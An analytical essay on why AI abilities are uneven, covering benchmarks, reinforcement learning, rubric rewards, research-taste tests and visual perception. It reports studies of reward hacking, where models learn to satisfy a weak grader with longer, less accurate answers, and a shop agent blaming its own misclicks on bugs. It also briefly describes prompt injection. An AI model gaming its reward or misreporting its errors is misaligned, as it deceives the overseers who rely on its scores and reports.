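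Computing power that a model uses while answering has a different effect. Gans treats a period of reasoning as an additional, noisy estimate of the answer. If the noise has variance s, reasoning reduces the uncertainty from u to us/(u + s). It therefore helps most where the uncertainty is greatest, and it keeps the uncertainty below s, however large u is.

### A puzzle solver that fails on solved puzzles

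It's usually hard to tell where the known points are in a real model. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a language model only on the 15-puzzle, a 4×4 grid of numbered tiles with one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order.

Bhatia generated a million random starting boards and had an ordinary program solve them. Each solution became a sequence of 16 symbols for the starting board, one for each move, and a period at the end. A GPT that began with random weights learned to predict the next symbol. On 3,000 new boards, it reproduced the program's exact moves 2,996 times, solved two boards by another route and failed on two. It could hardly have memorized the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards.

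Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from the solution. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the period. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

The cause was the use of random boards for training. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training set probably had no such starting boards. The training data did contain the last move of the puzzle a million times, since every solution ends with it. But that move always came at the end of a long sequence, never directly after the description of a board, so the model learned how to finish a puzzle without learning to recognize one that was nearly finished.

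More data of the same kind would close this gap very slowly. Ten million random boards would include about three within 20 moves of the solution, and the solved board is one of ten trillion arrangements. Deliberately adding a few thousand easy boards would probably help far more. Gans's assumption that known points are equally dense fails badly here, because almost none of them are easy boards.

Developers of large language models can't always get ten times more data. Aschenbrenner noted that Meta's Llama 3 had trained on over 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), while a large archive of the web held perhaps 30 trillion with duplicates removed. He expected developers to find ways around this "data wall" but considered it a serious source of uncertainty.

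Large models learn from much more varied data than Bhatia used, so his experiment shows how such gaps can arise, but not how common they are. Varied training data did not guarantee success on sliding puzzles. Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four language models the 8-puzzle, a smaller version with a 3×3 grid, and did not let them run code. With corrective feedback, some models solved puzzles, often by long and indirect routes. In another test, a separate program offered the models only valid moves, and none solved any puzzles.

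### How the early gaps closed

Arithmetic is a good test of the argument from scale because it improved over several generations of models. Aschenbrenner writes that GPT-2 could barely count to five and that GPT-3 managed some very basic sums. According to *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), GPT-4 still had trouble multiplying four-digit numbers without a calculator.

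*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested eight leading models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Almost all of them compared and sorted numbers perfectly, and they added very well even with little or no reasoning. In multiplication and division, no model got more than about 60% of the digits right before its first error without long reasoning. Models that reasoned at length did much better, but they wrote 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation.

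Scale may well have closed the gap in addition, since the models no longer needed to write out much working. For multiplication, the models of 2025 depended on long reasoning or on a calculator, which gives the right answer as long as the model uses it when needed. Kreitner and colleagues describe both as crutches. They also showed that small models could learn basic arithmetic almost perfectly when a single token encoded each number's binary digits, so the usual practice of splitting numbers into several tokens was part of the problem.

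*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* reports an experiment that supports Aschenbrenner's idea of hobbled abilities. Models learned from multiplication examples, only some of which showed the working. When as few as 10% of the examples showed it, a model that always chose the likeliest next symbol got almost every problem wrong, because it usually skipped straight to an answer. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100%. The model already produced correct working some of the time, and rewards for right answers made it do so consistently.

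More data and computing power have helped less with counting letters. GPT-4 received "strawberry" as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", and had to learn from indirect evidence which letters each token contained. Rabe and colleagues found that variations in the word's capitalization, spacing and punctuation involve 22 different tokens, so a model has to learn much the same spelling many times. They report that even models with hundreds of billions of weights, trained on trillions of tokens, struggled to count the r's reliably. Their remedy was to add each token's spelling to the model's input, which took almost no additional computation.

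By January 2026 many models could answer the strawberry question, but Rabe and colleagues found that recent ones still got small variations wrong. One would expect this if developers had trained models on the famous question, though it doesn't prove that they did. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* predicts that AI companies might fix the failures it describes as soon as they read about them, and argues that success on those same tasks would then provide "zero evidence" of progress toward general intelligence. That is reasonable for the published questions, but if a model also passes new variants, the repair was broad and the model has really improved.

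Small models that anyone can download were bad at counting letters even in recent tests. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, all from 2024, scored barely above the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always gave the same answer, usually "one".

A model may fail at a task even when it has the knowledge it needs. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, examined small Llama and Qwen models that failed to count how often a word appeared in a list. A simple program could read the correct count from the activity inside the network with near-perfect accuracy. Near the end of the network, one block of calculations replaced the correct count with a fixed wrong answer, and disabling that block changed the output. In Gans's model, this kind of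 failure can't occur, because an AI always gives the best answer its knowledge allows. More data might still fix the faulty block, but not by filling in a missing fact.

Some gaps closed on short versions of a task but remained on longer ones. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that the best models of the time could reliably count one word in a paragraph but did much worse when they had to count several words at once. They also made more errors on longer paragraphs. These longer tasks were more tedious but no harder to understand. There was a similar gap in March 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had to find particular passages in a text. Its accuracy was 97.3% for short texts and 36.6% for the longest, according to OpenAI figures cited in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026). Kirgis adds that the latest Claude models handled long texts much better.

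Progress on common sense has been more straightforward. SimpleBench consists of questions that are easy for people, such as how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan after three minutes. Kirgis reports that advanced high-school students score about 75%, and that OpenAI's o1 scored about half that, even though it could do graduate-level mathematics. By March 2026 the best models had roughly caught up with people. Kirgis warns that some of the gain may come from tuning models to the benchmark.

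### Whether scores rise together

If scale lifts every ability, a new model should beat its predecessor on nearly every test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has collected scores that allow a rough check of this for 2024 and 2025. The table compares two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models, using the best listed result for each.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4o to GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.1 |
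|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 49% to 85% | 55% to 77% |
| SimpleBench | Common sense | 18% to 57% | 41% to 60% |
| VPCT | Simple physical scenes | 40% to 66% | 33% to 33% |
| FrontierMath | Research-level mathematics | 0% to 25% | 2% to 7% |

OpenAI's models improved on all four tests. Anthropic's improved on three but made no progress in understanding physical scenes from pictures. The two companies' newer models were about equally good at common sense, but GPT-5 scored twice as high as Anthropic's model on physical scenes and more than three times as high in mathematics. Progress was broad, but the order in which abilities improved differed between the companies, which is hard to explain if every ability depends mainly on scale. The scores are raw percentages, so they can't show whether either company's models became more even across abilities.

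*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* looked for unevenness within a single kind of task by asking 30 versions of language models to propose as many distinct ideas as they could for each of 155 scientific questions. Weak models produced few ideas for any question. Strong ones produced very many for some questions and hardly any for others, so the range widened as the average rose. This looks like the opposite of Gans's result, in which scaling narrows the absolute spread of errors. The difference may come mostly from what is being measured. Errors can't fall below zero, so they bunch together as a model improves, whereas the number of ideas has no upper limit.

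Stronger models sometimes do worse than weaker ones. Kirgis points to a test of factual knowledge in which a model may decline to answer, and reports that more capable models tend to have higher hallucination rates, with GPT-5.4 doing worse than GPT-5.2. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including refusals, so it can rise even when a model gives fewer wrong answers. For example, if an older model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 50%. A newer model that gets 70 right and 21 wrong and declines 9 has a rate of 70%. The newer model knows more, but it is less likely to decline when it doesn't know the answer.

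Consistency has also lagged behind accuracy. Kirgis and other researchers at Princeton ran models on each task several times and recorded whether the result, the steps and the cost varied between runs. Newer models were much more accurate, but the consistency of their results improved more slowly, and the consistency of their steps and costs hardly changed. A user who had seen a model succeed at a task once still couldn't be sure it would succeed again.

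The broadest recent evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which examined four measures of progress. Around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, progress sped up on three of them: an overall index of AI capabilities, the length of the software tasks that models can complete, and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models brought an immediate jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, tests unusual machine-learning problems and allows only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data to compare against.

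More computing power was part of the change, since reasoning models use a lot of it to work through each problem. But progress sped up mostly on measures of mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked. Epoch AI cautions that abilities that are harder to check may not have improved as quickly.

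## Why training on checkable tasks widens some gaps, and how developers close others

AI models probably improved fastest at mathematics and programming because they can practice them without a person marking their work. In a common version of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model writes 16 answers to one problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If four are right, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the steps that led to the right answers more likely, because those answers scored 0.75 above the average, and makes the steps that led to the wrong ones less likely, because they scored 0.25 below it. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. This training therefore improves a model on tasks where a program can check the answers and the model already gets some right.

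### What a model can practice

Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), listed three conditions for this kind of practice: the model must be able to start over, make a great many attempts, and have each one scored automatically. Writing proofs in Lean meets all three. The model can begin again after a failed proof, thousands of copies can work at once, and the checker accepts or rejects each result on validity alone.

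Planning a conference meets none of them well. Each attempt takes months and involves a real venue, nobody can rerun it with the same guests, and the guests may disagree about how it went. Business strategy is worse because, as Toner points out, nobody has a good way of telling what will work years later. Her most everyday example is arranging a child's summer from a jumble of camps, reviews and friends' plans, which is not intellectually demanding but is very hard to turn into a reward.

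In *Verifiability*, a post that MarketNews republished, Karpathy says that skill at tasks that can't easily be checked must either carry over from other training or come from weaker methods such as imitating people. He thinks this is why AI progress is jagged. Checkable skills can quickly surpass those of the best experts, while creative and strategic work lags behind.

Checkability can't be the whole explanation, however. In a later post that traeai reproduces, Karpathy asks how the same model can reorganize a 100,000-line program yet advise someone to walk to the car wash to get their car washed. The car-wash question has a right answer, and a company could easily write thousands like it. Karpathy's further explanation is that companies choose training tasks according to expected revenue. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy still expects everything to be automatable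 eventually, with checkability mainly determining the order.

### Context, opponents and physical work

Checkability is one of four reasons Toner gave in October 2025 for expecting jaggedness to last. Another is that some work involves context that nobody can paste into a model's input. A program is already text, but a colleague of Toner's who manages grants at Georgetown has to use several awkward web portals, work out which guidance is out of date, and know whom to call for an exception.

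*The Shape of AI* (2025), an essay in Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, describes how researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine many medical studies to establish what the evidence supports. The job took two days instead of about 12 work-years, and the AI was more accurate than human reviewers. However, it could not open supplementary files or e-mail authors to ask for unpublished data. These obstacles caused less than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to deal with them. Developers can fairly easily give a model access to files and e-mail, but teaching it which colleague to call is harder and may depend on the model learning on the job.

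Toner also expects AI to lag wherever someone is trying to make it fail. Companies on the open web and armies face such opponents, while a scientist using AI in the lab does not. One common attack is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. Opponents make jaggedness more harmful because they look for the weakest point, so a good average is little protection. Toner thought attacks were becoming somewhat harder. Two months later, in his review of 2025 as reposted by MarketNews, Karpathy still described models as seconds away from falling for a trick that would leak a user's data, though this was an impression rather than a measurement. Developers can often train against a known attack because they can check whether it worked, but attackers can keep inventing new ones.

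Physical work is Toner's remaining source of jaggedness. Some materials laboratories already mix compounds and measure the results automatically. Toner's husband, a chemist, instead builds a part, finds that it doesn't quite work, and builds another. On one visit, she saw a takeout container taped to his equipment. Karpathy's conditions explain much of the difference, because an automated laboratory can easily repeat its experiments and score the results. Simulation can meet the same conditions for some physical tasks. For example, *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* automates research on how four-legged robots navigate, but only in simulation.

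### A formal account of uneven training

In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) try to prove that uneven training must produce uneven abilities. In their model, the unevenness comes from what the training rewards rather than from chance, as it does in Gans's model of scattered knowledge.

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. Let g be the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, so that each step moves the weights by −ηg, where η is a small number. Let Cᵢ be the model's score on ability i, and let ∇Cᵢ be the direction in which that score rises fastest. One step then changes the score by about

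ΔCᵢ ≈ −η⟨∇Cᵢ, g⟩

The angle brackets denote a product that is large when the two directions are closely aligned and zero when they are at right angles. Shu and Wei define an ability's share of the step, which they call optimization energy, as

Eᵢ = |⟨∇Cᵢ, g⟩| / Σⱼ |⟨∇Cⱼ, g⟩|

The shares add up to 1. Multiplying each share by the length of its step and summing over the whole of training gives Wᵢ, the total amount of training that ability i receives. If Gᵢ is the ability's total gain and Ḡ the average gain across m abilities, their measure of jaggedness is the variance of the gains:

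V = (1/m) × Σ (Gᵢ − Ḡ)²

The main theorem sets a minimum:

V ≥ α² × Var(W) − K

Here α is the least that any ability gains from a unit of training, Var(W) is the variance of the amounts of training, and K allows for the error in treating each step as a straight line. The theorem implies that abilities can't all gain equally if training stays concentrated on a few of them.

This proves less than it seems to. Shu and Wei define an ability's share of a step by how much the step changes that ability, so uneven shares within any one step are uneven gains by definition. The theorem can fail over many steps. Suppose a unit of training raises one ability by 1 point and another by 4. A company that spends four units on the first ability and then one unit on the second raises both by 4 points. V is therefore 0, although the theorem requires at least 2.25 (with α = 1 and K = 0). The proof wrongly treats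 a minimum for each gain as a minimum for the difference between gains. The extreme case still holds, since an ability that receives almost no training will obviously gain almost nothing.

V also differs from the jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues. It compares gains without accounting for where each ability started, so a model that improved mainly at its weakest subject would have a high V even though its profile became flatter. V also has no human baseline. Shu and Wei assume that none of the abilities they consider gets worse, and they report no measurements of a real model.

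Shu and Wei's account of how abilities interact is more useful. Training on one ability helps another if both call for similar changes to the weights, and harms it if the changes conflict. When abilities are unrelated and the total amount of training is fixed, training one more leaves less for the others. So the effect of heavy training in mathematics on business strategy, for example, depends on how similar the weight changes for the two are, which researchers could measure. Shu and Wei predict that concentrated updates early in training will be a better predictor of later jaggedness than model size, and that adding an explicit objective for a neglected ability will restore it.

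### How a conspicuous weakness attracts effort

AI companies add training objectives to fix a weakness when it gets in their way. Ethan Mollick, in his newsletter One Useful Thing, borrows the term "reverse salient" from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems. Hughes used it for the single technical or social problem on which progress often stalled until engineers concentrated on it and the whole system moved forward. Mollick thinks that AI companies treat their models' weaknesses the same way, and that the models improved quickly at mathematics once it had become an obvious obstacle.

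His main example is presentation slides. By late 2025, models had been able to summarize a book for over a year, but Claude and ChatGPT had to write code to lay out the slides, and the results were a little dull. Google's new image generator, Nano Banana Pro, could draw legible text, so the company's NotebookLM application generated each slide as an image. Because the summarizing was already good enough, this one improvement in drawing made it useful for presentations in almost any style.

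In this example, the gap closed even though no program can check whether a slide looks good. Image generators learn largely from existing pictures, so imitation, which Karpathy considers a weaker method, can sometimes be enough, though it has not been for novels. In the Sana Labs interview, Mollick called AI's long fiction terrible. He said it is full of clichés and written in a single voice, and that nothing bad ever happens in its plots because companies have trained the models to be nice.

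Memory was the weak spot that had hardly improved when Mollick wrote the essay, although many companies were working on it. Some obstacles lie outside the AI. A model may suggest drug candidates ten times faster, but researchers still have to recruit patients for clinical trials and wait for the results.

Mollick expects many more sudden advances, each leaving new gaps where people are needed. If he is right, companies' focus on the weaknesses that users notice and will pay to remove explains both why gaps have closed and why jaggedness persists. The car-wash mistake is easy to notice but does little harm, so slides were a better target.

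### Rewarding work that is hard to check

If companies could reward good strategy or good prose as reliably as they reward a correct proof, the main source of unevenness would disappear. According to an O'Reilly article on Karpathy's argument, checking might be harder than training the models. The most developed attempt to reward such work replaces the single right answer with a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain or avoid. Another language model then grades answers against it.

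In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a strong model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, usually working from a good answer. Each criterion had a weight, such as 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important and 0.3 for optional. If a question had one criterion of each kind, an answer that met all but the optional one would earn 1.7 out of 2.0, a reward of 0.85. In the version that worked best, the grading model read all the criteria and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

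A small model trained with these rewards, Qwen2.5-7B, scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on the grader's ratings without a checklist. Both were tested on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria that doctors wrote. In a further comparison, the model scored 23.9% when trained on ratings alone, 32.0% with checklists written without a reference answer, and 35.9% with checklists based on one. Checklists therefore helped even without a reference answer, but they helped more with one, and a good reference answer may not exist for a business strategy.

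GPT-4o-mini both provided the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the gain could come from learning to write answers that it scores highly. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, doesn't have this problem but is much smaller, at up to 7%.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how serious the problem is. Every 25 training steps, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Often the answer had met only half of a two-part criterion or had only touched on the right topic. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

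Even with the better grader, training made the medical model's answers longer, less relevant and less accurate, though more complete. Strong judges using the checklists preferred the trained model to the untrained one on 85.8% of questions, but without the checklists the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. About 90% of the checklists' weight was for including something, and only about 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading or dull.

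These experiments used small models, and companies may have better methods that they don't publish. Other results are mixed. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining checkable and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone. In a small trial in *Autorubric* (2026), the average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then declined as training continued. For creative writing and reports, *R2-Write* (2026) found that human experts accepted about 90% of the model judges' evaluations. But the experts saw each judge's score and reasoning before deciding whether to agree, so they probably agreed more often than if they had scored the work themselves.

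### Whether automated AI research would remove the rest

People who think jaggedness is a passing phase expect AI to do the research needed to fix its own remaining weaknesses. That would require AI systems that are good at research in general, and the first direct measurements of whether they are came in 2026.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured research judgment separately from programming. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The eight tasks included choosing training data and fine-tuning models, and each attempt had 40 hours on one H100, a chip for AI work. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and models were compared with the best of them. A model that needed 20 hours to match what that expert achieved in 40 would have a multiplier of 2.

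Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores, regardless of computing time, doubled about every 15 months throughout. Models have therefore recently improved more in how quickly they reach good results than in how good their final results are.

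Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that can be scored quickly and reliably, unlike most of the tasks where AI is still weak. When they hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison favored the experts, who had known the rule. Opus 5.0 usually built its own test from public data that resembled what it expected. The older Opus 4.5 mostly tested itself on training data it had set aside, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. Newer models may be getting better at making their own measures of success, which the argument from automated research requires. But hiding the rule reduced both models' performance by a similar proportion.

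None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component absent from the published literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, which weakens this as evidence against AI. The experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest of them measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

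TasteVal gives the model its problem, so it can't measure the ability to choose one. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* compares choosing a problem to picking a mountain, and choosing an approach to deciding how to climb it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, came closer to measuring problem choice by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers, and most models scored close to chance. The sample is small, and the right answers are researchers' opinions, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks for disagreeing with them. Still, the two tests together suggest that AI's research ability is itself jagged. So does TasteVal alone, since a model's multiplier often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks.

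When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into an existing model of AI progress, the estimated chance that improving research judgment would by itself cause ever-faster progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the ability to choose problems improves as fast as the ability to design experiments, which someone who expects lasting jaggedness has no reason to accept.

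Automating more research could make some gaps harder to see. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* warns that automated research loops tend to drift into small refinements of whatever they measure. If the measure were a checklist like those Mahmoud and colleagues studied, faster research might mostly make answers longer.

Cheap research would help close minor gaps. An average TasteVal run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert. At the lower price, a company could afford to work on many weaknesses that are now unprofitable to fix, perhaps including bad advice about car washes. Someone would still have to notice these weaknesses, as Mollick did with Fable 5.2's dull poetry course.

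## Whether training on images, video and robot bodies closes the gaps in perception

Many well-known failures of AI models involve skills that people learn by looking and moving around, such as telling whether two circles overlap or where the hands of a clock point. Books and web pages contain little about these skills because writers assume that readers can see. One version of the transient view is that models have these gaps because they learned about the world through text. If so, training on images, video and a robot's own movements should close them.

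In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec used evolution to explain why perception is so hard to build into machines. Natural selection improved animals' sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and still difficult for people. Seeing feels easy only because the brain does most of the processing unconsciously. This explains why the gap exists but doesn't show that it will last, because a machine can learn from an enormous number of recorded images without repeating evolution.

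### How a model takes in a picture

A vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, first cuts the picture into small squares called patches. A part of the network called the vision encoder converts each patch into a list of numbers, taking the other patches into account. These lists enter the language model as tokens, alongside the words of the question. For example, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, becomes 16 × 16 = 256 tokens.

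Images can lose detail during processing. If the system shrinks a photograph from 1,792 pixels across to 224, a clock hand 4 pixels wide becomes half a pixel wide. Some models also merge neighboring patches of the image to save computing power.

Image encoders can also lose spatial relations. Developers have often trained them to match pictures with captions, and "a clock on a kitchen wall" fits the picture whether the clock shows ten past two or ten to six. The encoder can therefore match the caption without recording where the hands point. A long line in an image also reaches the language model in pieces, one per patch, and the model has to infer which pieces belong together.

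The timing of image training may also matter. Developers have usually added most images late, once the model is already good at language. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, instead recommends mixing text and images during pretraining. It reports that this improved both language and vision, whereas adapting a language model to vision afterward weakens one or the other.

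### Failures of seeing and failures of reasoning

A model that misreads a clock may have misjudged the angles of the hands or converted correct angles into the wrong hour. More visual training should help the model judge angles but would do little to improve the conversion.

*How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* reports that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip touched the labels around the dial, but did far worse when it stopped short of them. Converting the pointer's position into a reading is the same task in both cases, so the models must be misjudging where the pointer would land if extended. This is one reason the short hour hand is harder to read than the minute hand, and it probably affects speedometers and pressure gauges too.

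Reasoning at length doesn't seem to make up for poor visual perception. ClockBench, which Alek Safar launched in September 2025, tests models on 180 clock faces. On an early leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the version of the Chinese model Qwen 3-VL 235B that answers directly read 39.4% of the clocks correctly, while the version that reasons first read 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, compared with 11.1% for GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting. The companies trained these versions differently, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the lower scores.

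Other experiments have had similar results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarizes a 2025 test by Saxena and colleagues in which OpenAI's o1 correctly answered 80% of questions about calendars but correctly read fewer than 5% of clocks. Some of the calendar questions required date arithmetic, but o1 could have answered others from memory, such as those about well-known holidays.

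Training on more pictures of clocks had limited success in one experiment. In the 2025 study, which Stanford HAI also describes, Fu and colleagues trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models got better at reading clocks in familiar styles, but not clocks in real photographs or clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. When a model confused the hour hand with the minute hand, it also became worse at judging direction. Combining several visual cues may therefore be harder for the models than detecting any one of them.

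Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, studied why models fail on a much wider range of scenes. They wrote 522 questions about photographs and video clips, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why someone stopped running after a bus. They sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by cause. In 53% of cases the model had misjudged something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faced. In 41% it had failed to infer something that the picture only implied, and in 5% it had made a logical error.

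Those shares depend partly on the design of the test. Guo and colleagues left out questions that required calculation or specialist knowledge, so there was little room for errors of logic. They also classified 21% of the failures, in which the model missed a decisive visual cue, as failures of inference. If these are counted as failures of perception instead, perception accounts for about three-quarters of the errors.

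Letting the models re-examine an image with tools reduced some of these errors. Across four combinations of model and tools, total failures fell from 944 to 759, and missed cues from 154 to 110. But the models mistook objects that overlap in the picture for objects that touch or line up in space almost as often as before (101 times, down from 102). Guo and colleagues explain that zooming in on a flat image can't recover lost depth.

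People, however, answered about 95% of the physical and spatial questions correctly from the same flat images. They must have inferred the depth from what they already knew about solid objects. This is the best argument in these results for training on robot bodies, since people gain much of that knowledge by handling things.

Extra inspection can also add little accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on 161 questions about scientific images, with tools for running code and examining the pictures. In November 2026 the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60% to the GPT model's 59%.

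### How quickly the visual gaps are closing

In 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 failed a task based on the drawing of two crossing lines that Toner showed. She had not tried the task on her three-year-old, but thought the child could probably do it within a year.

Exam-style tests made such weaknesses easy to miss. By February 2026 the best model scored 88.2% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with diagrams and tables, within half a percentage point of the best human expert. But models can answer many of these questions from the text alone. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that models scored up to 42.9% with the pictures removed.

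BabyVision avoids this problem with 388 puzzles that require very little language and are based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, compared with 94.1% for adults, and in a pilot study it was about 20% behind six-year-olds. Models still had trouble with lines. On puzzles that involved connecting them, GPT-5.2 scored 31.6% and Gemini 13.2%, compared with 89.5% for people.

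Within months, models had almost caught up on this test. The technical report on a newer Moonshot model, *Kimi K3*, lists its score as 85.7% and those of four rivals as between 81.2% and 90.5%. These models could run Python code, so a program may have done some of the measuring or tracing that a person does by eye. Chen and colleagues had also collected 1,400 similar puzzles to study the effect of training, so developers knew how to make practice material. The models' unaided sight therefore probably improved less than their scores did.

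Clock reading has improved more gradually. When the ClockBench test launched, the best model scored 13.3% and people scored 89.1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Stanford HAI gives the best model's score as 50.1% in one passage and 50.6% in another, and people's score as about 90%. The 50.6% is GPT-5.4's score in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, which led a popular ranking of chatbots that month, read only 8.9% of the clocks. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 66.7% on the updated leaderboard by September 2026.

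The models also made larger errors. People who misread a clock were typically off by three minutes, while the models that Stanford HAI describes were off by one to three hours. A three-hour error may come from confusing the hands, rather than from the slight carelessness that puts a person three minutes out.

Illingworth argues that this gap narrowed because each clock has a right answer and anyone can generate unlimited labeled examples. If so, clock reading improved much as mathematics did, through targeted practice on a checkable task. That improvement would not be evidence that richer input improves perception in general.

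Other results are harder to explain by practice on a known test. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models draw floor plans of 50 apartments from about 20 photographs of each. A random plan scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 out of 1 for accuracy in transcribing printed string quartets, and that its successor scored 0.84.

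People were still far ahead of models in October 2026 on the questions that Guo and colleagues wrote, answering 93.1% correctly, compared with 53.6% for GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), by Elorian, which built the test with Scale AI, gives examples of the models' errors. In one photograph the wind blows a striped flag toward the camera, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered, on every attempt, that the wind was blowing from right to left. They also said that two more books would not fit on a library shelf that had space for them.

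The human score is high partly because of how the questions were selected. Guo and colleagues kept a question only if three reviewers in turn approved its answer, and they discarded about 85% of their drafts. A test made only of questions on which people agree will favor people. But this can't explain most of the 40-point difference, because the models' answers were often plainly wrong.

With the help of Python, Kimi K3 did nearly as well as adults on the children's puzzles, but it scored only 25.5% on this test. A high score on one visual test evidently does little to predict the score on another, which favors the view that jaggedness will last.

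The same results are also evidence for the transient view. Guo and colleagues conclude that this kind of intuition has so far lagged behind as models have scaled, yet successive models in their table improved quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5%, Opus 5 30.5% and Opus 5.5 44.6%. The questions were new, so developers could hardly have trained on them, and the models' general ability to interpret scenes was probably improving.

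Models also don't all have the same weak spots. GPT-6 Astra was the best model overall but correctly answered only 22% of the questions about what is within reach, while Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered 59%. There were few such questions, but the difference is too large for chance alone to explain, so whatever limits Astra on them does not limit every vision-language model.

Computers are an easier setting, because a screen is flat and its contents are mostly text. Even so, Toner recalls that in 2025 a Gemini model with its own online shop reported a string of technical bugs, most of which were its own misclicks. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary tasks on a real operating system, the best score rose during 2025 from about 12% to 66.3%, which Stanford HAI says was within 6 points of the human score.

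More recently, GPT-6 Astra found the right spot to click in screenshots of professional software 92.7% of the time, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 72.6% on a harder successor to OSWorld, though this figure includes credit for partly finished tasks and OpenAI gives no human score for comparison.

### What robots and world models add

A robot foundation model applies the methods behind language models to movement. Developers typically take a vision-language model and train it further on recordings of robots at work, so that it produces motor commands as well as words. Google DeepMind's RT-2, an early example from 2023, could use knowledge from the web to handle objects that were not in its robot recordings. The hypothesis about embodiment requires transfer in the other direction too, from handling objects to reasoning about them.

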